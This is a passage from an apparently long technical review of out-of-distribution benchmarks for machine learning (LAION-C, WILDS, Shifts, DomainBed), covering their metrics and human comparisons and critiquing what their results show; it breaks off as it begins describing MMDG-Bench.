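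No LAION-C scores for the leading models of 2026 seem to be public. Yang, Chen and Huang (2026) used the benchmark in *Back to Source* to compare methods that adapt a model while it is running. They tested a mid-sized network and chose the middle intensity because the distortions are so difficult.

### The comparison with people

Nineteen students each classified 600 of the images in a darkened laboratory, 11,400 trials in total. They saw each image for 2.5 seconds, then had two seconds to click on one of 16 icons. The table compares their accuracy with the highest score among the models that *LAION-C* lists individually.

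| Distortion | Average person | Best person | Best model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mosaic | 50.8% | 58.0% | 53.6% |
| Vertical Lines | 43.6% | 55.3% | 58.2% |
| Glitched | 71.0% | 78.7% | 78.2% |
| Luminance Checkerboard | 53.1% | 63.4% | 98.6% |
| Geometric Shapes | 34.3% | 40.4% | 81.0% |
| Stickers | 29.1% | 35.7% | 53.4% |

*LAION-C* calls this result a paradigm shift, because people had far outperformed models on distorted images only a few years earlier. Time pressure does not explain the result. According to *Low-Pass Filtering Improves Behavioral Alignment of Vision Models* (2026), a widely used earlier test showed people each image for 200 milliseconds, followed by a burst of visual noise.

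The overall averages still make the comparison look more precise than it is. Each student apparently saw only two of the six distortions, so about six people saw each one. The "best human observer" score of 55.2% averages the best individual score on each distortion, so nobody achieved it on the whole test. With about 300 images per person and distortion, the gaps on Mosaic, Vertical Lines and Glitched are small enough to be due to chance.

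On Mosaic, Vertical Lines and Glitched alone, EVA would average 57.7% and the best people 64.0%, so the models' overall lead comes from the other three distortions. Whether models or people score higher therefore depends on which distortions are included. The data for two distortions are also inconsistent. For the CLIP-based model used in the fine-tuning check, the published scores at the five intensities average about 12% on Geometric Shapes and 45% on Stickers, but the summary gives 64.4% and 24.6%. The averages for the other four distortions match the summary.

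Models also seem to reach their answers differently. On heavily covered images, some apparently identify the object from whatever background is still visible. To compare mistakes, *LAION-C* uses error consistency,

κ = (p_o − p_e) / (1 − p_e),

where p_o is the share of images on which a person and a model are both right or both wrong, and p_e is the share expected by chance. Suppose that the person is right on 50% of images and the model on 70%. Chance agreement is then 0.35 + 0.15 = 0.5, and if they actually agree on 70% of images, κ is 0.4. The values for LAION-C were no higher than about 0.45.

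That number is hard to judge without knowing how much people agree with one another, which can't be measured on LAION-C because it has only one human answer per image. *Do Machines Fail Like Humans?* (Xu, Dickens and colleagues, 2026) reports this agreement for an older set of distorted photographs. People's errors were more like other people's than like any model's, which supports the view that models use different strategies from people.

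### How far the new images are from web data

LAION-C gives three kinds of evidence that its images are more OOD for web-trained models than ImageNet-C's. The most direct is a search of LAION-400M, which shows that images like ImageNet-C's exist on the web but not how common they are. There is no matching search for LAION-C's mosaics or glitch effects, though both are familiar styles of digital art and the code for Glitched was inspired by a public image-editing tool.

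Another argument, from *LAION-C*, is that if models trained on web data solve one test almost perfectly and struggle with another, the harder test is probably further from their training data. On versions of the two benchmarks with the same 16 classes, the models' scores levelled off on ImageNet-C and varied widely on LAION-C.

A benchmark's difficulty is poor evidence that its images lie far from the training data, because images can be hard for other reasons. A photograph blurred beyond recognition is impossible to classify however many blurred photographs a model has trained on. In LAION-C, the Stickers and Geometric Shapes distortions cover more than 90% of the object at the highest intensity. Inferring distance from difficulty is also partly circular, because the researchers chose distortions that models found challenging and set the top intensity so that either people or a standard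 vision model would do no better than guessing. A benchmark built this way would be hard even if its distortions were common on the web.

The fine-tuning check separates the two better. If training on a distortion removes most of the errors, unfamiliarity was probably the main cause. Fine-tuning cut the error rate on Vertical Lines from 48.8% to 6.4%, but a third of the answers on Stickers were still wrong. Running the same check on ImageNet-C would show whether unfamiliarity explains less of its remaining error.

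Xu and colleagues do define OOD by difficulty, for a different purpose. People have no known training set from which to measure a distance, so the study measures how far a distortion lowers human accuracy:

Δ = (mean logit accuracy on distorted images − mean logit accuracy on clean images) / s,

where s is the standard deviation of logit accuracy on the clean images. This puts blur, noise and contrast on a common scale, and exposes conditions so severe that people merely guess. But human difficulty says little about what is unfamiliar to a model. Luminance Checkerboard held the average student to 53.1%, while one CLIP-based model scored 98.6%.

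The remaining evidence is a feature distance, the Fréchet inception distance (FID). A neural network turns every image into a list of numbers, its features, and the FID compares the mean μ and covariance Σ of those features in two collections:

FID = ‖μ₁ − μ₂‖² + Tr(Σ₁ + Σ₂ − 2(Σ₁Σ₂)^½).

*LAION-C* reports a distance (FID) of about 70 between its images and LAION, against about 40 for ImageNet-C, using features from a CLIP-trained network. Unlike difficulty, the FID does not depend on whether a model gets the answer right, but it does depend on what CLIP's features capture, and CLIP is one of the models whose familiarity with the images is in question. Part of the distance must come from subject matter, because LAION-C covers only 16 kinds of object and LAION, which was collected from the web, covers far more. Measuring the distance from LAION to the same photographs without distortions would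 have shown how much.

The FID also compares whole collections, so it cannot rule out close matches between individual images. A collection of only blurred photographs would lie some distance from LAION even if LAION contained all of them. Together, the evidence makes it plausible that LAION-C's images are less familiar than ImageNet-C's, but it does not show that they are absent from web data.

### Training CLIP without the similar images

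A more decisive test is to remove the suspect images and retrain the model. Two studies with the same lead author did this to examine CLIP's performance on drawings and other renditions, and reached conflicting conclusions.

Mayilvahanan, Wiedemer and colleagues (2023), in *Does CLIP's Generalization Performance Mainly Stem from High Train-Test Similarity?*, found that about 3.1% of the drawings in ImageNet-Sketch had near-duplicates in LAION-400M, compared with 0.04% in ImageNet's training set. CLIP correctly classified up to 69% of the drawings with near-duplicates but only 35% of those with no similar counterpart.

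They then found the closest ImageNet training image to each test drawing and deleted every LAION image that was closer to the drawing than that. This removed 8.3 million of about 201 million images and left the drawings as far from CLIP's training data as from ImageNet's, at least by this measure of similarity. CLIP's accuracy on ImageNet-Sketch fell from 50.2% to 44.8%, still far above the roughly 14% expected of an ImageNet-trained model with the same ID accuracy. The study concluded that images similar to the test drawings were not the main reason for CLIP's success, which it attributed to the scale and diversity of the training data.

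However, the deletion removed only individual close matches, so the style remained in the training data. For a test drawing of a dog, it removed similar drawings of dogs but kept drawings of other animals. The study acknowledged this and explained that it was unclear how to define "all drawings" well enough to remove them.

For *In Search of Forgotten Domain Generalization* (2024), Mayilvahanan, Zimmermann and colleagues labelled 19,000 LAION images by hand as photographs, renditions or ambiguous, and trained classifiers to sort the rest. Even after images had been removed for six test sets, at least 6.4% of the earlier study's training data, or around 11 million images, were renditions. Mayilvahanan and colleagues then trained one CLIP model on 57 million images classified as photographs, and compared it with another trained on a random LAION sample of the same size.

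On test sets cleaned in the same way, the photograph-only model scored 17.8% on renditions and the other model scored 39.6%. The photograph-only model did slightly better on photographs (39.7% against 37.0%), so its lower accuracy on renditions was not due to generally worse training data. Replacing 13 million of its training photographs with renditions raised its accuracy on renditions to 40.8%. The relative loss in accuracy was similar for training sets of 4 million to 57 million images, so the researchers conjecture that it would persist at larger scales.

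The measurements are compatible, because the two studies removed different things. CLIP can recognise a drawing of a dog without having trained on similar drawings of dogs, provided that it has trained on other drawings. It does much worse on drawings if it has trained only on photographs. Much of the benefit came from renditions in particular, so the 2023 explanation that scale and diversity in general account for the result does not hold. The 2024 description of CLIP's OOD generalisation as an illusion is a little too strong, because in the same experiments a model trained on more photographs needed fewer renditions to reach a given accuracy on them.

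Neither experiment covers ImageNet-C's corruptions. The 2024 result makes it likely that blurred web images help models with blurred test images, but confirming this would require training a model on web data with the blurred images removed.

### Artificial images and real use

*LAION-C* presents its distortions as a proxy for unseen challenges. If web data already contain every realistic kind of damage, only artificial kinds can test how a model reacts to something new. This is a reasonable argument for studying generalisation, but it does not show that a model that handles mosaics will also handle images from an unfamiliar camera or hospital. On ImageNet, robustness to synthetic shifts had been a poor predictor of robustness to natural ones, and LAION-C does not test whether its scores predict performance in use.

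LAION-C and ImageNet-C rank models in a broadly similar order. Among 40 models that scored at least 60% on ImageNet-C, the rank correlation between the two benchmarks (Kendall's τ) was 0.66, which means that, ignoring ties, they put about 83% of pairs of models in the same order.

Some of the distortions are closer to real conditions than others. Objects in ordinary scenes are often partly hidden or unevenly lit, but few cameras produce anything like Vertical Lines. A high score on the realistic distortions can still mislead if the model relies on the background. A classifier that recognises a boat from the surrounding water may do well on Stickers and fail on a boat parked in a driveway.

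## WILDS and Shifts: benchmarks that span several kinds of data

WILDS, a collection of ten datasets by Koh and colleagues, covers shifts that arise in ordinary use, such as a move to a new hospital or country, rather than deliberate alterations to photographs like those in ImageNet-C and LAION-C. Shifts, a smaller collection from researchers at Yandex and several universities, covers other kinds of data and also tests whether a model's uncertainty rises when it is likely to be wrong.

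Koh and colleagues worked with specialists in each field and selected datasets by three criteria:

- The shift causes a large drop in the performance of models trained by ERM.
- The split between training and test data, and the metric, reflect a real use.
- The problem looks solvable, because the training data cover several domains and each example carries a label for its domain.

The table gives their results for ERM. All scores are percentages except those for PovertyMap, which are correlations.

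| Dataset | Input and task | Domain | Metric | ID | OOD |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| iWildCam | Camera-trap photo: name the species | Camera | Macro F1 | 47.0 | 31.0 |
| Camelyon17 | Tissue slide: tumour or not | Hospital | Accuracy | 93.2 | 70.3 |
| RxRx1 | Microscope image of cells: identify the genetic treatment | Experimental batch | Accuracy | 39.8 | 29.9 |
| OGB-MolPCBA | Molecule: predict 128 laboratory results | Molecular scaffold | Average precision | 34.4 | 27.2 |
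| GlobalWheat | Field photo: locate the wheat heads | Place, time and sensor | Accuracy, averaged over domains | 63.3 | 49.6 |
| CivilComments | Online comment: toxic or not | Demographic group mentioned | Worst-group accuracy | 92.2 | 56.0 |
| FMoW | Satellite image: classify land use | Year and region | Worst-region accuracy | 48.6 | 32.3 |
| PovertyMap | Satellite image: estimate household wealth | Country, urban or rural | Lower of urban and rural correlations | 0.60 | 0.45 |
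| Amazon | Product review: predict the star rating | Reviewer | Accuracy for the reviewer at the 10th percentile | 71.9 | 53.8 |
| Py150 | Python code: predict the next token | Code repository | Accuracy on class and method names | 75.4 | 67.9 |

Macro F1 scores each species separately for missed and false identifications, then averages the scores, so a rare species counts as much as a common one. A scaffold is a group of molecules with a similar structure. The meaning of the ID column varies between rows, so the sizes of the drops are not directly comparable.

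### Tumours, comments and code

Camelyon17 has about 450,000 small square images of lymph-node tissue, taken from 50 slides, ten from each of five Dutch hospitals. Developers train models on images from three hospitals, choose the training settings using a fourth, and test on the fifth. Accuracy was 93.2% on other images from the training hospitals, 84.9% at the fourth hospital and 70.3% at the fifth.

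The 23-point drop depends on several choices and on chance. Koh and colleagues picked the fifth hospital for the test because its slides looked most different from the rest. The ID squares come from the same 30 slides as the training squares, so the ID score doesn't measure accuracy on new patients, even at the same hospitals. When Koh and colleagues chose the settings by accuracy at the training hospitals instead of the fourth hospital, the scores became 98.7% and 65.8%, a drop of 33 points. Across ten training runs that differed only in random seed, accuracy at the fifth hospital had a standard deviation of 6.4 points.

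Some of the loss in accuracy seems to come from the shift. Moving one of the fifth hospital's ten slides into the training data raised accuracy on the other nine from 71.0% to 82.9%. But developers can't predict how a model will perform at a sixth hospital from results at a single test hospital.

CivilComments tests subpopulation shift. It contains about 450,000 comments on news articles, which paid workers labelled as toxic or non-toxic and for mentions of eight identities, such as female, Muslim or Black. The toxic and non-toxic comments that mention each identity form separate groups, and the score is the lowest accuracy across these 16 groups. ERM classified 92.2% of all comments correctly, but only 56.0% in the worst group.

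The motive for the dataset was earlier evidence that classifiers flag harmless comments for mentioning a minority. ERM's worst failures, however, were mostly toxic comments that it missed. Toxic comments are the smaller class in the data, and the model missed over 40% of those that mention religions other than Christianity and Islam. Giving toxic and non-toxic comments equal weight in training raised worst-group accuracy to 69.2% and lowered the average to 89.8%. After this kind of balancing, the classifier still showed the expected bias, wrongly flagging about 28% of non-toxic comments that mention Black people and 7% of those that mention Christians. A single worst-group score does not distinguish missed toxic comments from wrongly flagged harmless ones, though a moderator would deal with them differently.

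Py150 tests code completion, in which a model suggests the next piece of code as a programmer types. It contains 150,000 Python files from 8,421 GitHub repositories. The model correctly predicted 75.4% of class and method names in new files from the training repositories and 67.9% in unfamiliar repositories, a drop of 7.5 points. Koh and colleagues score only these names because programmers mostly use code completion for them. Over all tokens, the drop was 4.9 points, since brackets and keywords are much the same in every repository.

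Py150 also had the problem that later affected ImageNet-C. Its starting model had already trained on a public collection of code that overlaps with Py150, so every overlapping repository was put in the training set. This kept the test repositories unfamiliar to the model, but it was possible only because the model's earlier training data was known.

### Which ID score to compare with

Developers usually measure ID performance on held-out data from the training distribution. Koh and colleagues argue that this mixes two things, the cost of the shift and any difference in difficulty between the two sets of data. Let P be the training distribution and Q the test distribution, and write A(P,Q) for the accuracy on Q of a model trained on P. The usual gap then splits into two parts:

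A(P,P) − A(P,Q) = [A(P,P) − A(Q,Q)] + [A(Q,Q) − A(P,Q)]

The first bracket is the difference in difficulty between the distributions, which would remain even if developers trained a separate model for each. The second is the performance lost by training on the wrong distribution. Isolating it requires testing both models on the same data from Q.

GlobalWheat uses photographs of fields in which plant breeders want to count wheat heads, the grain-bearing tips of the plants. The training photographs come from Europe and the test photographs from North America and Australia. A model trained on the European photographs scored 77.1% on other photographs from the same sites and 51.2% on the test set. But wheat grows more densely in some regions, and crowded heads are harder to tell apart, so even a model trained on photographs from those regions might score lower there.

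Measuring A(Q,Q) directly would require as many labelled photographs from the test regions as from Europe, and these rarely exist. Koh and colleagues therefore use a "mixed-to-test" comparison. They moved half of the test photographs into the training set, removed as many European ones to keep its size constant, and tested on the other half. This model scored 63.3%, and the original model scored 49.6% on the same photographs. Using the mixed model's score as an estimate of A(Q,Q), the gap becomes

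77.1 − 49.6 = (77.1 − 63.3) + (63.3 − 49.6) = 13.8 + 13.7.

By this estimate, only half of the apparent loss comes from the shift. The true share could be larger, because the mixed model has to fit both distributions and may do worse on Q than a model trained only on Q. The loss also varied widely by site. The original model came within about a point of the mixed one on a set of Canadian photographs but was 31 points behind on a set from Arizona.

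The usual comparison can also understate a shift. On RxRx1, it gives a drop of 6.0 points, while the mixed-to-test comparison gives a drop of 9.9, because the ID test set happened to contain more of a cell type on which the model did poorly.

Koh and colleagues used mixed-to-test scores for four of the ten datasets: RxRx1, GlobalWheat, FMoW and PovertyMap. They kept the usual comparison for iWildCam and Py150 because they had split many cameras and repositories between the training and test sets largely at random, so neither set should be harder than the other. For OGB-MolPCBA, they compared the official split with a random one.

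The weakest of these comparisons are in CivilComments and Amazon, where the ID score is the average over everyone and the OOD score is the result for those on whom the model does worst. On Amazon, average accuracy was 71.9%, and accuracy for the reviewer at the 10th percentile was 53.8%. Each reviewer has only 75 test reviews, and Koh and colleagues calculate that chance alone would put the 10th percentile at 65.4% if the model were equally good for everyone. Among reviewers whose other reviews were in the training data, the 10th percentile was 57.3%, so moving to unfamiliar reviewers accounts for only 3.5 points of the 18-point gap, and chance for about 6.5. Much of the rest is probably variation between reviewers, some of whom may write reviews that give little clue to their rating.

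Results on FMoW's satellite images show that shifts in time and region can reduce accuracy more together than either does alone. On images from the training years, the model's accuracy was 69.1% in Africa, higher than in Asia, Europe or the Americas. On images from 2016 onwards, it was 32.3% in Africa and above 55% in every other region. Testing on new years but reporting only average accuracy would have missed this drop, as would comparing regions using only old images. Label shift may be part of the cause, because the mix of land uses in the African images differs from that elsewhere.

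### The datasets that did not qualify

WILDS includes only datasets with a large drop in performance, so it cannot show how often real shifts do harm. Koh and colleagues acknowledge this and describe several datasets they examined and left out.

Some involved reviews that also appear in WILDS. A model trained on Amazon reviews from 2000 to 2013 scored at most 1.1 points lower in any year from 2014 to 2018 than a model trained on those later years. Shifts between product categories sometimes lowered accuracy. Changes of user and year in Yelp reviews of local businesses also tended to cause only modest losses.

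Driving scenes gave a similar result. On BDD100K, a dataset of car-camera images, models had to identify which of nine kinds of object were present, such as buses and traffic lights. Training in New York and testing in California lowered accuracy from 87.9% to 86.9%. A model trained on a mix of day and night images did slightly better on non-daytime test images than on the mix. Other researchers had found that models did substantially worse at night on the same dataset when the task was to outline or locate objects. Koh and colleagues suggest that detecting tail lights is easier than drawing an accurate box around a dark car. If so, the harm from a shift depends on the task as well as the images.

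The most instructive dataset left out of WILDS is a set of police records from New York. Under the city's "stop-and-frisk" policy, officers stopped pedestrians they suspected of carrying weapons. The task was to predict from the officer's form whether the pedestrian had a weapon. Koh and colleagues oppose the policy and any automated version of it, but used the records as a realistic example of biased data.

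Koh and colleagues set each model's threshold so that it found 60% of all weapons, then measured its precision, the share of flagged people who were in fact armed. Precision was 36% for White pedestrians, 18% for Hispanic pedestrians and 14% for Black pedestrians. A shortage of training data on the groups with low precision is unlikely to be the cause, because Black and Hispanic people made up more than 90% of the stops. When they trained the same kind of model on the same number of stops, all of Black pedestrians, its precision for Black pedestrians was 13%, no better than before. Doing the same for the Bronx, the borough with the lowest precision, also brought no improvement.

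So the disparity was real, but distribution shift did not cause it. Koh and colleagues think the records are noisier for some groups, possibly because of how the police chose whom to stop. Precision also falls when fewer of the people stopped are armed, and officers found weapons on a much smaller share of the Black people they stopped than of the White people they stopped. A training method designed for distribution shift would not have addressed either cause.

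CivilComments did not pass this check because comments that mention Black people make up less than 4% of its training data, too few to train a good model on them alone. Koh and colleagues acknowledge that some of its 36-point gap may therefore come from comments that human judges also disagree about.

WILDS also excluded a dataset on where proteins bind to DNA in different types of cell, even though performance fell on some unfamiliar cell types. Results varied greatly between cell types and between training runs, and for one of two proteins the model could not fit all the cell types at once even when it had trained on them. If a model can't do that, a low OOD score would reflect the model's limits more than the shift.

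Selecting datasets with large accuracy drops makes sense for comparing training methods, because a method can only recover accuracy that was lost. But it makes the average drop across WILDS useless for predicting how much accuracy a model will lose under another shift. The ten datasets show that losses of this size can happen in many fields, and the excluded datasets show that a change of year, place or user can also do little harm.

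### Training methods that use the domain labels

ERM ignores the domain labels in WILDS. Koh and colleagues compared it with three methods that use them:

- CORAL pushes the model's internal features to have the same statistics in every domain. To the ordinary loss it adds a penalty λ(‖μ_d − μ_e‖² + ‖C_d − C_e‖²) for pairs of domains d and e, where μ is the mean of the features, C is their covariance and λ sets the strength.
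- IRM (invariant risk minimisation) penalises features that would need a different final classifier in each domain, in the hope of keeping only associations that hold everywhere.
- Group DRO (distributionally robust optimisation) replaces the average loss with the loss of the worst domain. It looks for the model f that minimises max_d (1/n_d) Σ L(f(x_i), y_i), where the sum covers the n_d training examples in domain d.

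CORAL, IRM and Group DRO did not clearly beat ERM on any dataset except CivilComments. CORAL came closest on iWildCam, scoring 32.8 against ERM's 31.0, a difference within the variation between runs. On the other datasets, the methods often did worse than ERM. On OGB-MolPCBA, ERM scored 27.2, Group DRO 22.4, CORAL 17.9 and IRM 15.6, and the penalties in CORAL and IRM kept those models from fitting even the training data well. DomainBed, an earlier comparison on image datasets, had also found little advantage over ERM.

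The gains on CivilComments, the exception, owe little to the ideas behind the methods. Group DRO raised worst-group accuracy from 56.0% to 70.0%, but balancing toxic and non-toxic comments alone reached 69.2%. CORAL and IRM reached about 66%, which Koh and colleagues attribute to equal sampling from each group in their versions of both methods, not to the penalties.

The comparison may favour ERM somewhat, because Koh and colleagues generally chose settings such as the learning rate for ERM and reused them for the other methods, adjusting only the strength of the penalties. On most datasets, however, the weakest penalty they tried worked best, so CORAL and IRM did best when they were most like ERM. The result is evidence against these three methods as they stood in 2021, but domain labels might still help in some other way. Koh and colleagues expected progress because WILDS has many more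 domains than earlier datasets.

### Unlabelled data and later scores

Unlabelled data, which hospitals and satellites produce in large amounts, might also help. *Extending the WILDS Benchmark for Unsupervised Adaptation* (Sagawa, Koh and colleagues, 2021) added 14.5 million unlabelled examples to eight of the ten datasets. Py150 got none because code completion data always come with labels, and RxRx1 got none because unlabelled data are not usually available for it. This extension, WILDS 2.0, left the labelled data and metrics unchanged, so all earlier results remain directly comparable, according to the WILDS website.

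Sagawa and colleagues tested several ways of using the new data. Some methods, such as CORAL, align the features of labelled and unlabelled examples. In self-training, a model labels the new examples and then trains on those labels. In self-supervised pre-training, the model first learns from a task that needs no labels, such as filling in missing words.

The only clear gains were on Camelyon17 and FMoW. On Camelyon17, randomly changing the training images, including their colours, had already raised ERM's accuracy at the test hospital from 70.8% to 82.0%. Pre-training on unlabelled slides with the SwAV method raised it to 91.4%. On FMoW, the best self-training method improved worst-region accuracy from 34.8% to 37.8%. On the other six datasets, no method clearly beat ERM and many did worse.

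Most of these methods beat ERM when Sagawa and colleagues ran them on DomainNet, a popular test of moving from photographs to sketches. FixMatch, a self-training method, did very well there but scored 71.0% on Camelyon17, 11 points below ERM with the same image alterations. Results on DomainNet alone would therefore have been a poor guide to how well it works on hospital images. The successful methods relied on altering images in ways that leave the correct answer unchanged, and Sagawa and colleagues note that such alterations are less well developed for text and molecules.

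Four datasets have true labels for their "unlabelled" examples, so models could also be trained on those labels. Worst-region accuracy on FMoW then rose to 58.7% and the score on iWildCam rose from 32.2 to 44.0, so the additional images contained useful information that the methods had failed to extract. On the two text datasets, the true labels added less than three points, so more examples are evidently not enough when the metric measures performance on the worst-served groups or users.

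Later scores on some WILDS datasets are much higher. Wizwand's *Medical Image Classification on Camelyon17 OOD WILDS (test)*, a list of published results, gives a best accuracy of 95.4%, dated July 2024, for a self-supervised vision model. ERM with image changes designed for the task reached 92.1%. The finding about general-purpose methods still stands, because the main Camelyon17 leaderboard barred both pre-trained models and colour changes to keep the comparison fair. The higher scores show that knowing what differs between hospitals, mainly the staining, can remove most of the loss in accuracy.

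The highest iWildCam score in Wizwand's *Multiclass Classification on iWildCam WILDS 2.0 (OOD)* is 46, from a 2022 method for fine-tuning CLIP. Ordinary ERM with a large vision model scored 41.4, so most of the improvement over the original 31.0 seems to come from a stronger starting model. Neither WILDS nor Shifts appears to have public scores for the leading general-purpose models of 2026.

### Shifts: scoring uncertainty as well as accuracy

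Six of the ten WILDS datasets consist of images, and most of the tasks are classification. *Shifts* (Malinin, Gal and colleagues, 2021) covers three tasks chosen to fill some of these gaps: forecasting weather from tables of measurements, translating text, and predicting how vehicles near a self-driving car will move. The translation data include Reddit posts with slang and other unusual language.

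Shifts also differs from WILDS in requiring models to estimate their uncertainty. Malinin and colleagues assume that nobody can collect data for every situation, so a model will sometimes fail. They want it to give a high uncertainty estimate when it does, which would let a self-driving car, for example, hand control to a person. Their test sets mix ID and shifted data, and the model gets no information about which is which.

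One score covers both accuracy and uncertainty. The tester sorts a model's predictions from most to least certain and replaces the least certain ones with the correct answers, as if a human expert had taken over those cases. Plotting the remaining error against the share of predictions that the model keeps gives an "error-retention curve", and a smaller area under it is better. If e_1, …, e_n are the errors in order from most to least certain, the area is approximately

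(1/n) Σ_k [(1/n) Σ_{i≤k} e_i],

where k runs from 1 to n. Suppose that two models each get two of four cases wrong. If the wrong answers are the least certain, the errors in order are 0, 0, 1, 1 and the area is about 0.19. If they are the most certain, the order is 1, 1, 0, 0 and the area is about 0.44. Accuracy alone would rate the models equal.

A better area can come from fewer errors or from better uncertainty estimates, so a reader also needs the ordinary error to know which has improved. The score also assumes that the expert is always right.

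The weather task has 10 million rows, each with 123 measurements and outputs of forecasting models. The models were trained on data from tropical, dry and mild climates from September 2018 to early April 2019. The shifted test covered snowy and polar climates from mid-May to early July. Under this shift, the root mean square error in temperature rose from 1.60 °C to 2.60 °C, and accuracy at predicting the type of precipitation fell from 66.7% to 44.5%. Combining ten models improved all four scores, but precipitation accuracy still fell from 68.2% to 46.7%.

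Koh and colleagues' argument about wheat applies here too. The ID and shifted scores come from different climates and seasons, and one set may be harder to forecast, so these drops overstate or understate the effect of the shift by an unknown amount. The mix of precipitation types also changed. Always guessing the most common type was right 37.9% of the time on the ID data and 30.0% on the shifted data.

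*Shifts 2.0* (Malinin, Athanasopoulos and colleagues, 2022) added two tasks: estimating the power that cargo ships use and marking multiple sclerosis lesions in three-dimensional brain scans. The lesion models trained on 33 scans from four places in France and the Netherlands. They were scored on how well their markings overlapped with those of human experts, adjusted for how much lesion tissue each patient had. Scores fell by more than 10 points on scans from other places. A newer type of network scored about two points higher than the older one throughout, but its score fell by about as much.

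The final test scans come from Lausanne in Switzerland and are not public, for privacy reasons. Developers submit their models to be run on them, which also keeps the scans out of future training data. But the experts who marked the lesions changed along with the scanners. The reference marking for the French scans was a consensus of seven experts, while two experts in Lausanne produced a single marking. Some of the measured drop in performance may therefore be concept shift, where the same spot on a scan counts as a lesion in one hospital but not in another.

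## DomainBed and MMDG-Bench: ranking training methods on different datasets

On WILDS, training methods designed for distribution shift rarely did better than ERM. DomainBed and MMDG-Bench test such methods more widely by training many of them on the same data under the same rules. This matters because researchers who propose a method usually choose the datasets and tune the competing methods themselves, and either choice can produce a gain that the new method did not cause.

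### Choosing settings for an unseen domain

Both benchmarks use leave-one-domain-out testing. PACS, for example, is a dataset of 9,991 images in four domains: photographs, paintings, cartoons and sketches. Researchers train a model on three domains and test it on the fourth, then repeat this until each domain has been the test domain. If A_d is the accuracy on domain d of a model trained on all the others, the method's score over D domains is

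(1/D) Σ_d A_d.

Training methods also have hyperparameters, which are settings that a developer fixes in advance, such as the learning rate or the strength of a penalty. Developers normally try several values and keep the ones that work best on held-out data from the distribution they care about. In domain generalisation they have no such data. Some earlier papers did not explain how they had chosen their hyperparameters, as Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz point out in *In Search of Lost Domain Generalization* (2020), so their authors may have used the test data. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz compare three ways to choose:

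- Training-domain validation holds back part of each training domain, pools these held-back parts and keeps the settings with the highest accuracy on them. It assumes that the test domain resembles the training domains.
- Leave-one-domain-out cross-validation hides one training domain at a time and keeps the settings that do best on the hidden domains. It assumes that training and test domains come from a common population of domains.
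- Oracle selection uses labelled data from the test domain. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz do not consider this a valid way to run a benchmark, but it indicates how much better choices could help.

Cross-validation is closest to real use, but each trial model trains on one fewer domain. In *When Source-Domain Validation Fails to Transfer*, Zaveri (2026) tried a version of it on PACS and a sentiment dataset and found no consistent advantage over pooled validation, but cautions that this doesn't make the two equivalent. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz conclude that a training method is incomplete unless its inventors say how to choose its settings.

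### ERM against eight other methods

Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz built DomainBed, which compares ERM with eight other methods on seven image datasets. For each method and test domain, they tried 20 random combinations of hyperparameters. They repeated the whole study twice with new random choices, because a lucky search can make a method look good. In all, they trained 45,900 networks.

The table gives accuracy in per cent. Colored MNIST is a set of handwritten digits in which the relation between image and label changes from one domain to another, so it contains concept shift.

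| How settings were chosen | ERM, average | Best other method, average | ERM on Colored MNIST | IRM on Colored MNIST |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training-domain validation | 67.0 | 67.2 (CORAL) | 52.0 | 51.8 |
| Cross-validation | 63.8 | 64.7 (MMD) | 34.2 | 36.3 |
| Oracle selection | 68.9 | 69.4 (MMD) | 58.5 | 70.2 |

No method beat ERM's average by a full point under any of the three. MMD, like CORAL, pushes features to have the same distribution in every domain.

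IRM's result on Colored MNIST depended heavily on how its settings were chosen. It was 11.7 points ahead of ERM with oracle selection and slightly behind with training-domain validation. A researcher who tuned on the test domain could therefore report a large gain that developers could not obtain without labelled data from that domain. Colored MNIST accounts for about four-fifths of the difference between ERM's averages under training-domain validation and cross-validation, so the averages are weak evidence about which selection method is better for ordinary images.

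The methods differed more on individual datasets than in their average scores. Mixup, which trains on blends of images from different domains, beat ERM by 1.5 points on Office-Home, a set of images of everyday objects in four styles. On DomainNet, Mixup trailed ERM by 1.6 points and Group DRO trailed it by 7.5.

Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz's version of ERM also beat the best results they could find in earlier papers, scoring 85.7% against 84.5% on PACS and 67.5% against 65.5% on Office-Home. They credit a larger network, altered training images and careful tuning. They say this doesn't refute the earlier work, since other methods might gain from the same improvements. Five years later, *Domain Generalization Under Posterior Drift* (2025) still called the strength of ERM a persistent puzzle, and cited another study in which a better-tuned version of ERM beat all recent methods on DomainBed.

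The datasets limit what these results can show. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz themselves doubt that some of the datasets are realistic, because anyone who needed to classify cartoons would simply collect and label a few.

### What the networks had already learned

DomainBed has rules for tuning, but most of its networks were pretrained on labelled photographs from ImageNet. When the test domain also consists of photographs, a model may do well because of that pretraining. *Rethinking the Evaluation Protocol of Domain Generalization* (Yu, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) calls this leakage of information about the test domain.

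To look for it, they trained models by ERM in two ways. Fine-tuning updates the whole network, while linear probing updates only the last layer and so relies more on what the network learned from ImageNet. On PACS photographs, linear probing scored 97.7% and fine-tuning 97.4%, so adapting the whole network to paintings, cartoons and sketches did not help. On sketches, which look much less like ImageNet, linear probing scored 45.9% and fine-tuning 77.1%. On Office-Home, linear probing was 2.4 points ahead on average.

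Yu and colleagues recommend starting from networks pretrained on images without labels. With one such network, linear probing on Office-Home fell to 43.4%, well below fine-tuning at 57.3%. They take this as a sign of less leakage, but it could also mean that features learned without labels need more adjustment before they are useful for classifying objects. The network had also still trained on ImageNet's images.

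Changing the starting network reordered the ten methods tested, with Fishr falling from third to eighth and RSC rising from seventh to second. The differences in score behind these moves were small. Fishr went from 0.6 points above ERM to 0.3 below, and in a third ranking, which used a different type of network, second and seventh place were only 0.4 points apart. SWAD, which averages a network's weights over the course of training, came first in all three rankings and beat ERM by 2.0 to 3.3 points. DomainBed's finding therefore applies only to the methods it compared in 2020.

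Even under DomainBed's rules, researchers can also leak information from the test domain by narrowing the hyperparameter range in advance to values they know work there. Yu and colleagues suggest testing each trained model on several domains at once, because one set of hyperparameters is harder to fit to all of them. On one group of domains in NICO++, a dataset of photographs sorted by background, oracle selection raised accuracy by 0.49 points with one test domain and by 0.10 with three.

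Whether pretraining counts as leakage depends on the claim. A developer can use any pretraining that helps if the claim is only that a model will recognise photographs, but a researcher who claims that a method extracts something transferable from paintings and cartoons has to rule out that the model had already learned it during pretraining.

### MMDG-Bench: video, motors and sentiment

DomainBed contains only images. Dong, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Are We Making Progress in Multimodal Domain Generalization?*, extended the approach to models that combine several kinds of input, such as video and sound. Their benchmark, MMDG-Bench, has six datasets and three tasks:

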